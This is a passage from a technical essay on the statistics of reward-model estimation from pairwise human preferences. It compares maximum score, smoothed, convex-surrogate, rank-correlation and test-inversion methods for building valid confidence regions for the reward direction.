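The middle row follows from Horowitz's conditions for s = 2, ignoring a logarithm. It gives a rule for valid intervals when the reward is linear and the number of features is fixed. For instance, a developer could make the final λ proportional to n^0.22, which would raise it from 15 to 25 when the dataset grows from 100,000 to a million comparisons. Earlier values of λ don't matter if training ends at the best direction for the final λ.

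Aouad and colleagues don't use such a rule. Their maximum of 15 doesn't depend on n, they give no intervals, and their cube-root theorem covers the exact minimiser of the sign loss, not the direction that annealing finds. A developer who wants to apply Horowitz's theory must also control the length of θ. Otherwise, the ramp's steepness depends on λ times that length, so the ramp can get steeper during training just because θ gets longer.

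### Can a developer trust the bandwidth?

Horowitz's rule sets how fast λ should grow but not its size, which strongly affects coverage. Suppose s = 2 and a developer uses the normal formula without correcting for bias. Coverage falls to 72% if h is 50% above the value that minimises mean squared error, and to 19% if h is twice that value. Using half that value brings coverage to nearly 95% in large samples but makes the intervals 41% longer. In smaller samples, a small h makes the normal formula unreliable, as Horowitz's simulations showed. The bootstrap can fix that problem but not the bias from a large h, because the refits are centred on an estimate that already contains the bias.

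Horowitz gives a formula for the best h, but it depends on derivatives that the developer must estimate. The developer cannot establish from any dataset that these derivatives exist, because the choice probabilities could always have a wiggle too narrow for the comparisons to reveal. The logistic model of individual choice makes such wiggles unlikely, but annotators may not follow it. If some always choose the longer response, choice probabilities can jump where the responses are equally long.

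Even if the logistic model holds, the choice probabilities can bend arbitrarily sharply. Doubling everyone's weights halves the distance over which the probabilities change, so h has to shrink too. For any h, there are smooth populations whose choice probabilities bend sharply enough to make the interval invalid. The guarantee is therefore pointwise, unless the developer can bound the derivatives.

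Refitting with several bandwidths gives a partial check. If the estimate moves by much more than sampling error as h shrinks, the estimates at larger bandwidths are biased. Because the estimates share the same data, judging the movement requires their joint distribution. *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator* derives this distribution under weaker smoothness assumptions than Horowitz's. It also combines estimates from different bandwidths and ramps, so the result depends less on any single choice.

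Like the resampling methods, smoothing doesn't suit a reward with thousands of features. In the two-group example, with 100,000 comparisons and h = 0.09, only about 7,000 pairs have utility differences smaller than h. For a reward with 4,095 free weights, a similar number of pairs would have to determine all the weights and their curvature matrix.

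## Adding assumptions to regain ordinary confidence intervals

Even with smoothing, the estimate still depends on near-tied comparisons, because under Manski's condition a 90-to-10 split gives no more information about the direction than a 55-to-45 split. A developer who also assumes that a more lopsided split means a larger difference in average utility can use every comparison to estimate the direction. The estimate can then converge at the root-n rate with normal errors, and the standard bootstrap works.

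There are strong practical reasons to do this. The loss can be convex, in which case gradient descent finds its only minimum. Developers don't have to choose a subsample size or bandwidth. In the earlier example where everyone has the same weights, cross-entropy needed about 19,000 comparisons instead of a million. Developers already train with cross-entropy, so if it gave the right direction, they could report valid intervals without changing their training.

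### When a convex loss finds the right direction

Liu, Liu and colleagues work out when minimising a strictly convex surrogate loss gives the same direction as minimising the sign loss. Two such surrogates are cross-entropy and the pseudo-Huber loss, √(a² + t²) − t, where t is the score difference in favour of the chosen response. Let β be the true weights and T = X·β. They need X to have density near zero, as the sign estimator does, and give two other main conditions.

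- The single-index condition: the probability of choosing the first response depends on X only through T, and it is above one half when T is positive and below one half when T is negative.
- The linear-projection condition: for any other weights b, the mean of X·b among pairs with the same T is proportional to T.

The proof compares b with a multiple of β.

1. By the second condition, X·b = aT + W for some number a, where W averages zero among pairs with the same T.
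2. By the first condition, pairs with the same T have the same choice probability, so W varies the scores without helping to predict choices. A convex loss penalises such variation (this is Jensen's inequality). Suppose people choose the first response 70% of the time on some group of pairs. Giving every pair a score difference of 1 costs 0.61 per comparison in cross-entropy, while giving half of them 0 and the other half 2 costs 0.71. The weights aβ therefore do at least as well as b.
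3. A strictly convex loss has only one minimiser, so the minimiser must be a multiple of β. The multiple is positive, because scores that agree with the majority have a lower loss than reversed scores or no scores at all.

The linear-projection condition holds for every β if X has an elliptical distribution centred on zero, meaning that its density is constant on ellipses. The multivariate normal, Student's t and Laplace distributions are examples. The condition can fail when some features are discrete. Suppose detail follows a standard normal distribution, warmth is independently +1 or −1, and β = (1, 1). The mean warmth among pairs with the same T is then tanh(T), which is not linear in T, since it is 0.76 at T = 1 and only 0.995 at T = 3. A developer can check for elliptical features without human judgements, because the check involves only the difference vectors.

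The standard errors come from the matrix A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, where A is the curvature of the expected loss and B is the covariance matrix of one comparison's slope. Logistic regression software often uses A⁻¹/n by default, which is right only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. The developer should therefore ask for robust standard errors.

Liu, Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets for each of three distributions of two correlated features. The table shows their root-mean-square errors, converted to degrees, and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula with cross-entropy.

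| Features | Comparisons | Sign loss | Cross-entropy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 21.4° | 11.6° | 92.1% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 13.9° | 5.8° | 94.5% |
| Student's t | 250 | 19.6° | 10.1° | 92.5% |
| Student's t | 1,000 | 12.5° | 5.0° | 94.4% |
| Laplace | 250 | 23.0° | 12.4° | 91.6% |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 14.9° | 6.2° | 94.2% |

Quadrupling the data halved the error of cross-entropy, as expected from the root-n rate, and reduced the error of the sign loss by about 35%. With 250 comparisons, the bootstrap raised coverage to between 93% and 95%. But the simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same weights for everyone, so cross-entropy would find the right direction even without the linear-projection condition. These results therefore don't test the new theory for cross-entropy.

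A surrogate based on the normal distribution had an error of only 4.7° with 1,000 comparisons and normal features. This is suspiciously low, because cross-entropy is the maximum likelihood estimator here and should be at least as accurate in large samples. It probably happened because the simulation fixed the length of θ at 1, which is too short for that surrogate. Minimizing the loss then turns the estimate towards the direction in which the features vary most, which in this design is the true direction. With a different β, the same effect would cause bias. Step 2 of the proof compares b with aβ, so it works only if the length of θ is free.

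### People with different weights

The single-index condition usually fails when people value different things. Suppose weights vary normally across people with mean β and covariance matrix Ω. On a pair with difference vector X, a random person's utility difference is then normal with mean X·β and variance XᵀΩX. The probability of choosing the first response is the mean of

σ(X·β + √(XᵀΩX)·Z)

over a standard normal variable Z. It depends on how much people disagree about the pair as well as on X·β. If the average utility difference is 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time when they all agree on its value, but only 61% of the time when their utility differences have a standard deviation of 3.

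Manski's median condition does not imply the single-index condition, even when the noise distribution is strictly increasing at zero, though Liu, Liu and colleagues say it does. In this example, the noise has median zero for every pair, but its spread differs between pairs with the same average utility difference.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose everyone gives detail a weight of 1, while weights on warmth are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The average direction is 45°. If the difference vectors follow a standard normal distribution, the direction fitted with cross-entropy converges to about 32°. As in the two-group example from Aouad and colleagues, people with less predictable choices have more influence on the fit. A person with a warmth weight of −2 has about 1.6 times as much influence as one with a warmth weight of 4, although both are equally far from the mean.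 With 100,000 comparisons, a 95% interval extends about 1° on either side of 32°, and more data would narrow it without moving its center toward 45°. The fitted direction misranks about 7% of pairs.

Some disagreement is harmless. If people's weights are all positive multiples of the same vector, the choice probability depends only on X·β and the condition holds. Cross-entropy can also find the right direction when the condition fails, for example if weights vary equally in every direction around β and the features are independent normal variables with equal variances. Disagreement is dangerous when it is concentrated on particular features, which makes the fit underweight warmth in the example.

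A developer can partly test the single-index condition by comparing pairs with similar fitted scores. If votes on these pairs are consistently more evenly split when the responses differ in warmth than when they differ in detail, a single index cannot explain the choices.

### More flexible rewards do not solve the problem

A more flexible reward model might seem able to replace the assumptions about features. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, assume that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward. They state that minimising any classification-calibrated loss over all reward functions then preserves the true ranking. Minimising a loss from this broad class, which includes cross-entropy, gives each pair's score difference the right sign if that difference can be chosen freely.

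But a reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot set each pair's score difference independently. Suppose A beats B with 51% of the vote, A beats C with 55%, and B beats C with 99%. This can happen if A is slightly better on average but divisive. If the three pairs are equally common, the cross-entropy fit matches each response's average share of votes, which is 53% for A and 74% for B. It therefore ranks B above A, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function. The rank-preservation result holds for bounded losses such as the sigmoid loss, because multiplying a correct set of scores by a large number brings every pair close to its lowest possible loss simultaneously. But the sigmoid loss is a smoothed sign loss, so using it gives up convexity.

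*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves a different negative result for restricted classes such as neural networks. When every model in the class gives two near-synonymous responses almost the same score, a model that scores them equally has nearly the lowest possible surrogate loss, yet it can rank the pair wrongly every time under the paper's tie-breaking rule. So no general bound can guarantee that a small excess in surrogate loss means a small excess in ranking error. Near-ties again rule out a uniform guarantee, but this doesn't contradict the root-n theorem, which is pointwise (it concerns one fixed population as n grows).

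### Modelling the annotators' reliability

Instead of assuming that everyone is equally consistent, a developer can estimate how consistency varies. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that an annotator with characteristics z chooses the first response with probability

σ(s(z)·(r(x1) − r(x2))), with s(z) = ψ₀(z) + γ·ψ(z).

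The reward r is linear with weights θ, and s(z) is the annotator's "rationality". If one response's reward is higher by 1, an annotator with s = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. An annotator with negative s tends to choose the worse response. The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known features of the annotator. ψ₀ has no free coefficient because otherwise doubling s and halving r would leave every probability unchanged.

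The cross-entropy loss is convex in θ for fixed γ and in γ for fixed θ, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore takes a gradient step in θ, then one in γ, and repeats. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that it converges to the truth at the root-n rate if it starts close enough, the features are varied enough and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly. If the number of steps also grows fast enough with n, the errors are normal and a 95% interval for a response's reward is

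θ̂·φ(x) ± 1.96·√(φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)/n), where S = (I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ)⁻¹.

The I terms are blocks of the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood determines the parameters. The subtraction widens the interval to account for uncertainty about γ. In simulations with three reward features, coverage for the rewards of four chosen responses ranged from 92% to 94% with 200 comparisons and was about 95% with 600.

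They also fit the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using 80% for training and 2,048 features from the language model OPT-1.3B. The fitted rationality is 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, with a 95% interval from 0.277 to 0.289. That interval is suspiciously narrow, because in this model such a precise estimate from so few comparisons would require typical reward differences above 3, and the two pairs of answers they print differ in reward by 0.02 and 1.5. The formula also treats the comparisons as independent, although they come from about 1,500 annotators who contributed about 28 each on average.

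Another problem is that Liu, Lu and Sun calculate the interval for a difference between two responses by adding the variances of their rewards. They justify this by saying that the responses come from different language models, but both rewards use the same θ̂, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance is dᵀSd/n, where d is the difference between the two feature vectors. If each reward has a standard error of 0.4 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct standard error of the difference is 0.18, but adding variances gives 0.57. With a correlation of −0.5, adding variances makes the interval too short, and it covers the true difference only 89% of the time. They also offer a formula for dependent responses that gives a wider interval, which is safe but even less precise when the errors are positively correlated.

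With the simpler formula, they compared the language models Zephyr-7B and Dolly-7B on 805 prompts, counting a pair as a tie if its interval included zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so it had only six more wins than losses. The same intervals also give lower bounds for choosing cautiously among responses.

This model handles annotators who follow a shared ranking with different consistency, but not annotators with different values. Take the earlier two equal groups, with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), and suppose z identifies each annotator's group. The groups' directions are 117° apart, so the likelihood is highest when one group has negative rationality, meaning that the model treats it as tending to prefer lower-reward options. If the first group is the baseline with rationality 1, the second group's rationality is negative and the fitted direction is about −33°. The average direction is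 0°, so the error is about 33°, compared with 13° for ordinary cross-entropy. If the second group is the baseline, the fitted reward points the opposite way and misranks about four-fifths of pairs. In both cases, the interval narrows around the wrong direction as n grows.

### Leaving the link unknown

The link function turns a reward difference into a choice probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the logistic function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any increasing link function but assumes it is the same for every pair.

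Kallus learns the policy directly. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy π satisfies r(x) = τ·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels from the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, and the unknown link can absorb τ. The choice probability therefore depends only on the difference in log(π/π_ref) between the two responses, which takes the place of X·β. Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy.

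- The profiled method finds the increasing curve that best predicts choices from each candidate policy's index, then selects the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. Kallus proves that it converges to the optimal policy but gives no rate.
- The orthogonalised method estimates the choice probability as a smooth function of the index and inserts this estimate into the likelihood. Errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only through terms such as their squares, so they become negligible if the curve is smooth enough. For a simple class of policies, the policy error shrinks at almost the root-n rate.
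- The ranking method checks whether comparisons in which people chose the first response have a higher index than those in which they chose the second. It doesn't need to estimate the link, but it can be much slower for rich classes of policies. In one case, its guaranteed rate is about n^(−1/12), against n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised method.

Under Manski's condition, even unlimited data determines only the ranking of responses unless the reward class is very restricted, for example linear. Assuming a common link speeds up convergence. With at least three sufficiently varied responses per prompt, it also makes it possible to learn the relative sizes of reward differences, which a policy with a KL penalty depends on. The difference between responses 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, and only one scale (up to a constant factor) makes these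 sums consistent.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus mixed two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that fits the policy with a logistic link, did worse as the shift increased. The orthogonalised method gave the highest reward throughout. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, although the profiled and orthogonalised methods were noisier. Both experiments use the same link for every pair, so they test the effect of assuming the wrong link shape but not the effect of disagreement that varies between pairs.

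Kallus gives bounds on policy error but no confidence intervals. These bounds contain unknown constants, so a developer can't use them to list the decided pairs. For linear rewards, an older form of the ranking method does give confidence intervals.

### Ranking pairs of comparisons

That older method is the maximum rank correlation estimator, which the econometrician Aaron Han introduced in 1987. Fan, Han and colleagues (2019), in *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions*, write it as the θ that maximises

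(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ 1(Y_i > Y_j)·1(X_i·θ > X_j·θ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different comparisons and 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. θ gains a point whenever a comparison in which the annotator chose the first response has a higher index than one in which the annotator chose the second.

In the earlier five-comparison example, annotators chose the first response in comparisons 1, 2 and 5 and the second in comparisons 3 and 4, which gives six pairs of comparisons to order. Every direction between 0° and 45° orders all six correctly, and no other direction does. By contrast, the sign loss had two separate arcs of best directions on the same data.

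The objective still jumps, and yet the estimator converges at the root-n rate. The Hoeffding decomposition shows why, by splitting the objective into three parts:

expected value + average of g(comparison i, θ) + remainder.

We get g by holding comparison i fixed and averaging over all the comparisons it could be paired with. If the annotator chose the first response in comparison i, that comparison's contribution depends on the share of comparisons with the opposite choice whose index is below X_i·θ. This share changes smoothly with θ because the other comparisons' indices are spread over a continuous range. The sign loss uses the same threshold, zero, for every comparison, so each comparison's contribution still jumps when its index crosses that threshold.

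If θ turns by a small angle δ, g changes by an amount proportional to δ for a typical comparison. The average of g therefore has noise of order δ/√n, as with a kinked loss, and balancing this against a loss of δ² gives the root-n rate. The remainder still contains jumps, but it averages about n² uncorrelated terms. The share of these terms that change is proportional to δ, so the remainder's noise is of order √δ/n. Ignoring constants, at δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000 this is a tenth of the noise in the average of g. Fan and colleagues credit the econometrician Robert Sherman with first noticing this smoothing and using it to prove that the errors are normal. *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (2020) uses the same decomposition.

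The extra thresholds are informative only if equally lopsided votes mean equal differences in average utility. Suppose one pair of responses has an average utility difference of 1, but people disagree strongly about it, so 61% choose the better response. Another pair has a difference of 0.6, but everyone agrees on its value, so 65% choose the better response. Maximum rank correlation favours directions that give the second pair the higher index, despite its smaller difference in average utility. Disagreement concentrated on some features can therefore move the estimate away from average utility, as it does with cross-entropy. Kallus's methods have the same weakness, which Kallus acknowledges by noting that maximum score allows the link to vary from pair to pair.

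Even if everyone shares a link, normal intervals need a lot of data when there are many features. Fan and colleagues let the number of features p grow with n. The estimation error can still shrink like √(p/n), but their guarantee for the normal approximation often requires n to be much larger than p², which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. In their simulations, the normal approximation got worse quickly as p increased. They also found that the step size for estimating the covariance matrix has to depend on p, so the developer must again choose a tuning parameter.

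## Confidence sets that need no limit distribution

The methods so far start from an estimate and work out how far it is likely to be from the truth. This requires a convergence rate and a limit distribution, or assumptions strong enough to make the errors normal. A developer can avoid these requirements by using test inversion, which means testing every candidate direction separately and keeping those the test doesn't reject. If the test rejects the true direction at most 5% of the time, the remaining directions form a 95% confidence region. The region misses the true direction only when the test rejects it, so the developer doesn't need to correct for testing infinitely many directions.

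This suits the sign loss well. A simple test is valid at every sample size and with any number of features. It stays valid when several directions fit the data equally well, and when training stops far short of the best direction, as it usually must because the sign loss is so hard to minimise exactly.

### Testing a rival on held-out comparisons

The simplest version has four steps.

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves, and fit a direction θ̂ to the first half by any method.
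2. For a rival direction θ, find the comparisons in the second half that θ̂ and θ rank differently. Call their number m.
3. Count how many of these θ̂ ranks the way the annotator did. Call this number k.
4. Reject θ if m fair coin flips would produce k or more heads at most 5% of the time.

Suppose θ̂ and a rival disagree on 400 held-out comparisons, and let k be the number on which the annotator sides with θ̂. If annotators were equally likely to side with either, k would average 200 with a standard deviation of 10. The test rejects the rival when k is at least 217, because 400 fair coin flips produce at least 217 heads just under 5% of the time and at least 216 heads about 6% of the time. The table shows how often the test rejects a rival for different shares of annotators siding with θ̂.

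| Comparisons in dispute | Cutoff | 52% side with θ̂ | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 10% | 24% | 62% |
| 400 | 217 | 20% | 64% | 99% |
| 1,600 | 834 | 47% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To see why the test is valid, let θ* be the direction with the lowest expected sign loss, and let q be the probability that an annotator sides with θ̂ on a comparison that θ̂ and θ* rank differently. The two directions' losses differ only on those comparisons, so

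expected loss of θ̂ − expected loss of θ* = 2·P(they differ)·(1 − 2q).

The left side can't be negative, because θ* has the lowest loss, so q is at most ½. The developer chose θ̂ without looking at the second half, so the m choices in dispute are independent and each favours θ̂ with probability q. Then k is binomial with parameters m and q, and it reaches the cutoff no more often than the number of heads in m fair coin flips does. The test therefore rejects θ* at most 5% of the time, with no approximation.

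The argument uses only random sampling and the definition of θ*, so it doesn't require symmetry, a density of difference vectors near zero, or even a linear reward. (Interpreting θ* as the direction of average utility still relies on symmetry.) If Manski's median condition holds, the test is valid for any fixed set of pairs, because annotators side with the true direction at least half the time on every pair. The developer could then spend the annotation budget on pairs that θ̂ and an important rival rank differently.

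The test assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the 400 comparisons in dispute come from 40 annotators who judged ten each, and the correlation between one annotator's choices is 0.1, the standard deviation of k rises from 10 to 13.8 and the test rejects a true direction about 12% of the time. Chiang and Rafi address this problem for resampling. Here a developer can reduce it by splitting the data by annotator and computing the standard error from annotators' totals.

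### A poor fit costs width

The test is valid for any θ̂, but a poor θ̂ gives a large region. In the earlier two-group example, cross-entropy converges to a direction 13° from the truth. If the developer uses this estimate as θ̂, the region won't shrink to a point however much data there is, because every direction with a lower expected loss than θ̂ stays in it. These directions extend from θ̂ through the truth to a similar distance on the other side. A developer should therefore train θ̂ with something close to the sign loss, such as the annealed sigmoid.

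The confidence region is fairly wide even when the fit is perfect. In the example where everyone has the same weights, suppose θ̂ is exactly right and 50,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are held out. A rival 7° away differs from θ̂ on about 1,900 of the held-out comparisons, but these are near-ties, and annotators side with θ̂ on only 51.9% of them. The test therefore rejects the rival only about half the time. In contrast, 95% of sign estimates computed from all 100,000 comparisons fall within 3.9° of the truth.

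Splitting the data accounts for part of the difference. With all 100,000 comparisons held out, the test would reject a rival 5.5° away half the time. The developer can recover some of the loss by running the procedure twice, swapping the halves the second time, using a 2.5% test each time and keeping the directions that neither test rejects.

### The same idea for any loss

*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* develops this approach for any quantity that minimises an expected loss. Its 95% region contains every θ for which

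held-out loss of θ − held-out loss of θ̂ ≤ 1.645·s/√n₂,

where n₂ is the number of held-out observations and s is the standard deviation of the difference in loss across them. For the sign loss, the difference is zero when the two directions agree and ±2 when they don't. With 400 comparisons in dispute out of several thousand, the rule again rejects the rival at 217.

This version relies on a normal approximation. For the maximum score problem, the proof assumes that the share of pairs that two directions rank differently is at least proportional to the distance between them. The approximation then works if θ̂ and the true direction differ on many held-out comparisons, so an extremely accurate θ̂ can make it fail. The binomial test doesn't have this problem. If θ̂ and a rival direction differ on only four comparisons, the rival stays in the confidence set even if all four favor θ̂, because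 that result (a 1 in 16 chance) isn't significant.

Coverage is usually above 95%, because the cutoff allows for θ̂ being as good as the truth. If θ̂ is worse by one standard error, the test rejects the truth only about 0.4% of the time. In the example where everyone has the same weights, with the sign estimator as θ̂ and equal halves, large-sample formulas give coverage of about 97%.

In the two-feature simulations where subsampling sometimes fell well short of its nominal coverage, these nominal 90% regions had coverage close to 90% or higher in all three designs. They shrank at close to the best possible rates, which are n^(−1/2), n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/5) in the three designs, although the procedure does not require knowing those rates. With 200 comparisons and 10 to 50 features, coverage stayed above 90% and rose with the number of features.

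The simulations also use logistic regression as θ̂ to illustrate a fit that converges to the wrong direction, but it probably converges to the right one here. The simulated features are normal and the choice probability depends only on the difference in average utility. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that cross-entropy finds the right direction under those conditions. This experiment therefore hardly tests bad fits, although the theory covers them.

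### A test that uses every comparison

Rosen and Ura avoid splitting the data. They assume that the noise in each choice is equally likely to be positive or negative given the pairs, and that its signs are independent across comparisons. They don't require continuous features or a unique best direction. To test a candidate direction b:

1. Choose a set of rivals without looking at the annotators' choices.
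2. For each rival, take the comparisons where b ranks the first response higher and the rival ranks the second higher. If there are c of them and annotators chose against b in k, compute approximately (2k − c)/√c. Do the same for comparisons where b ranks the second response higher.
3. Let T be the largest of these values over all rivals, or zero if they are all negative.
4. Replace every annotator's choice with a fair coin flip and recompute T. Repeat many times, and reject b if the actual T exceeds the 95th percentile of the results.

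The coin flips represent the worst case for a true direction, where people are evenly split on every pair. Suppose b is the true direction and the first response scores higher under b. The annotator chooses that response whenever the noise is above −X·b, which is negative. Let the coin come up heads, meaning the first response is chosen, whenever the noise is above zero. Whenever the coin comes up heads, the annotator also chooses the first response. Real choices therefore agree with b at least as often as the coins do, so the real T is never larger than the T from the coins. This holds in every dataset, so the test is valid at every sample size.

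Rosen and Ura also prove that no smaller critical value would be valid for this T. If a direction agrees with the majority on every pair in the data, no valid test of any kind can reject it more than 5% of the time. The comparisons contain no evidence against such a direction, though it might still rank new pairs wrongly.

The closely related split-sample test uses one rival, θ̂, chosen with other data, so its cutoff is only 1.645 standard errors. A test with 500 rivals, each compared in two ways, needs a higher cutoff because it takes the largest of 1,000 values. A Bonferroni correction would put that cutoff at 3.9 standard errors, or about 239 out of 400, although the simulated cutoff is lower because the values are correlated. The advantage of the 500-rival test is that it uses twice as many comparisons as the split-sample test.

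The developer would need a rival from every region that the difference vectors define to use all the information in the data, and there are far too many regions for that. Rosen and Ura used 500 rivals in their simulations and found that the test performed well against several existing methods. Doubling the number to 1,000 made little difference with five features.

That finding is unlikely to hold with thousands of features. Almost any rival chosen without looking at the choices would then be nearly perpendicular to the true direction, so it would rank pairs about as well as chance. b would lose to such a rival only if it ranked pairs worse than chance. A fitted rival is much harder to beat, which favours the split-sample test for large reward models.

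### The sign estimator's own bound

The bound that Aouad and colleagues use to prove the cube-root rate might seem to give a region directly. In full, the angle between the sign estimator and the true direction is, with probability at least 1 − 2η, at most

(K/C₀)^(2/3)·((d − 1 + log(log(n)/η))/n)^(1/3) + √(log(log(n)/η)/n)

for all n above some n₀. Here d is the number of features.

C₀ measures how sharply the expected loss rises near the truth. It is a product of quantities that include the length of the average weight vector, the smallest density of difference vectors within some distance of zero, and the share of people whose weights are close to average in the least favourable direction. K measures how much sampling noise can obscure that rise, and it grows with the number of features and the largest density. The theorem gives both constants only up to unspecified factors. The sample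 size n₀, beyond which the estimate is roughly right, is also unknown.

The bound depends heavily on the constants, through the ratio K/C₀. With two features, 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, it is about 3° if the ratio is 1, 11° if it is 10, and 52° if it is 100. The bound shrinks at the same rate in all three cases, but a developer can't tell which case applies.

With many features, the bound is useless even in a favourable case. If the difference vectors are spread uniformly over a ball, K/C₀ grows like √d and the main term is of order (d²/n)^(1/3). For 2,880 features and 200,000 comparisons, this is 3.5 radians before including any other constants, which exceeds the largest possible angle between two directions (3.14 radians). If the lower bound on the density holds only out to 90% of the ball's radius, C₀ shrinks by a further factor of about 10^132.

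### Thousands of features

Leaving out K and C₀ gives a more optimistic figure. With the same numbers of features and comparisons, from the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, (d/n)^(1/3) is 0.24 radians, or 14°. The actual error in that experiment was 41°.

The same dependence on d/n appears in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* (2019), which derives the maximum score estimator's rate when the number of features d grows with the number of comparisons n. With the ordinary share of near-ties, the rate is ((d/n)·log(n/d))^(1/3), and no estimator can beat it by more than a logarithmic factor under the same assumptions. Ten times as many features therefore require roughly ten times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

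This limit also applies to valid regions. When there are fewer held-out comparisons than features, as in the earlier example with 4,096 features, some directions usually match every choice. The region includes all of these directions, and for almost any new pair, some rank it one way and some the other. The region therefore has at least 95% coverage but leaves practically every new pair undecided.

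More data helps slowly. Suppose there are 2,880 independent normal features with equal variances, all annotators have the same weights (a vector of length one), θ̂ is exactly right, and 100,000 comparisons are held out. A typical new pair is so close to perpendicular to θ̂ that turning the direction by about 1° reverses its ranking. The turned direction disagrees with θ̂ on about 590 held-out comparisons, and annotators side with θ̂ on 50.3% of them. The test rejects the turned direction only 7% of the time. Rejecting it half the time would take about 13 million held-out comparisons, and the developer would still have to reject all the other directions that reverse the pair. Real features vary much more along some combinations than others, so the requirement may be smaller in practice, but this example suggests that a valid confidence set can be far too large to be useful.

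Some researchers handle large numbers of features by assuming that only a few matter. *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* (2019) adds a penalty on the weights to the smoothed maximum score estimator, but the estimator still converges more slowly than root-n. *Test of Significance for High-dimensional Thresholds* (2021) develops significance tests for models of this kind. The assumption that only a few features matter is hard to defend for a language model's internal features, because nothing in training makes average utility depend on only a few of the 2,880 features.

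In practice developers learn the features too. The split-sample test still works if the developer trains the whole network on the first half, freezes the features and tests directions on the second half. The region then covers the best direction for those features, which may differ from average utility if the features leave out something people care about.

There is little theory about the error of the full network. Luo and colleagues bound the regret of deep reward models trained by maximum likelihood. Their bound depends on the sample size N through the factor N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where β is the smoothness of the true reward and d is now the dimension of the network's input. With β = 2 and d = 2,880, increasing N from one comparison to 200,000 reduces this factor by less than 1%. They prove convergence for a fixed d but do not give confidence sets.

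### Searching for a direction that reverses a pair

Testing one direction takes only a single pass over the held-out comparisons. But to call a pair decided, the developer must show that *no* surviving direction reverses it. The developer can do this by checking angles around the circle when there are only two features. With many features, the developer has to find the reversing direction that does best on the held-out data, which is essentially the same problem as minimising the sign loss. Aouad and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

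Optimisation error is more dangerous in the search over the confidence region than in training. A poor θ̂ from training makes the region larger but leaves it valid, whereas a poor search can miss a direction that belongs to the region, leading the developer to call an undecided pair decided and lose the 95% guarantee.

*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* gives a search method for estimating the region's width. The method starts at θ̂, turns towards a random perpendicular direction, and uses bisection to find the largest angle that stays inside the region. It repeats this in other directions until the largest angle stops growing. The paper doesn't analyse the method formally, and bisection can miss gaps or separate pieces of the region, so the result is best read as a lower bound on the width.

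A safer search could use mixed-integer programming, which Rosen and Ura cite as a way to compute the maximum score estimator. Even when they stop early, solvers for these programs can report an upper bound on how well any direction could do. If the bound shows that no direction that reverses the pair's ranking could do well enough to stay in the confidence set, the pair is decided. These bounds tend to be loose when there are many features, so the developer would leave more pairs undecided than necessary, but the guarantee would hold.

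Discrete features make the search easier. If each response has only a few ratings on a short scale, many comparisons share the same difference vector, and the developer can estimate the majority choice for each one. Every clear majority puts a linear constraint on the weights. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2025) uses linear programming for this setting, where the data are usually consistent with many possible weights. Horowitz and Lee also find conditions under which leaving a case unclassified is the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and derive lower bounds on the probability of classifying correctly.

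For large reward models, the most practical option may be to test a finite list. The developer trains, say, 50 reward models on the first half of the data, with different losses, features and starting points. One of them serves as θ̂, and the binomial test compares each of the others with it on the second half. The proof above applies with the list in place of the set of all directions, so the survivors include the best model on the list in at least 95% of datasets. The search is then easy, because the developer can check how each survivor ranks a pair. If they all agree, the developer can conclude, with the same 95% confidence, that the best model on the list ranks the pair that way, but average utility may rank it the other way.

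## Does disagreement among people justify the slower estimator?

A developer can keep cross-entropy's fast rate and ordinary confidence intervals if disagreement distorts its estimate only slightly. If the distortion is large, those intervals shrink around the wrong direction with more data, and the slower sign loss may be worth using.

### How cross-entropy weighs people

Suppose person i has weight vector β_i and the difference vectors X are normal with mean zero. Aouad and colleagues show that cross-entropy then converges to the direction of

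the mean over people of w(β_i)·β_i, where w(β) = E[σ′(X·β)].

Average utility uses the unweighted mean of β_i. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), w(β) is the variance of a person's choice, averaged over pairs. This variance is 0.25 for someone who picks each response half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same one 99% of the time, which is why people with more predictable choices had less influence on the fit in the earlier examples.

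The formula takes two steps to derive.

1. At the minimum of the loss, the fitted weights θ satisfy E[σ(X·θ)X] = E[σ(X·β_i)X].
2. For normal X with covariance matrix Σ, Stein's lemma says that E[σ(X·β)X] = w(β)·Σβ. Applying it to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves w(θ)·θ equal to the mean of w(β_i)·β_i.

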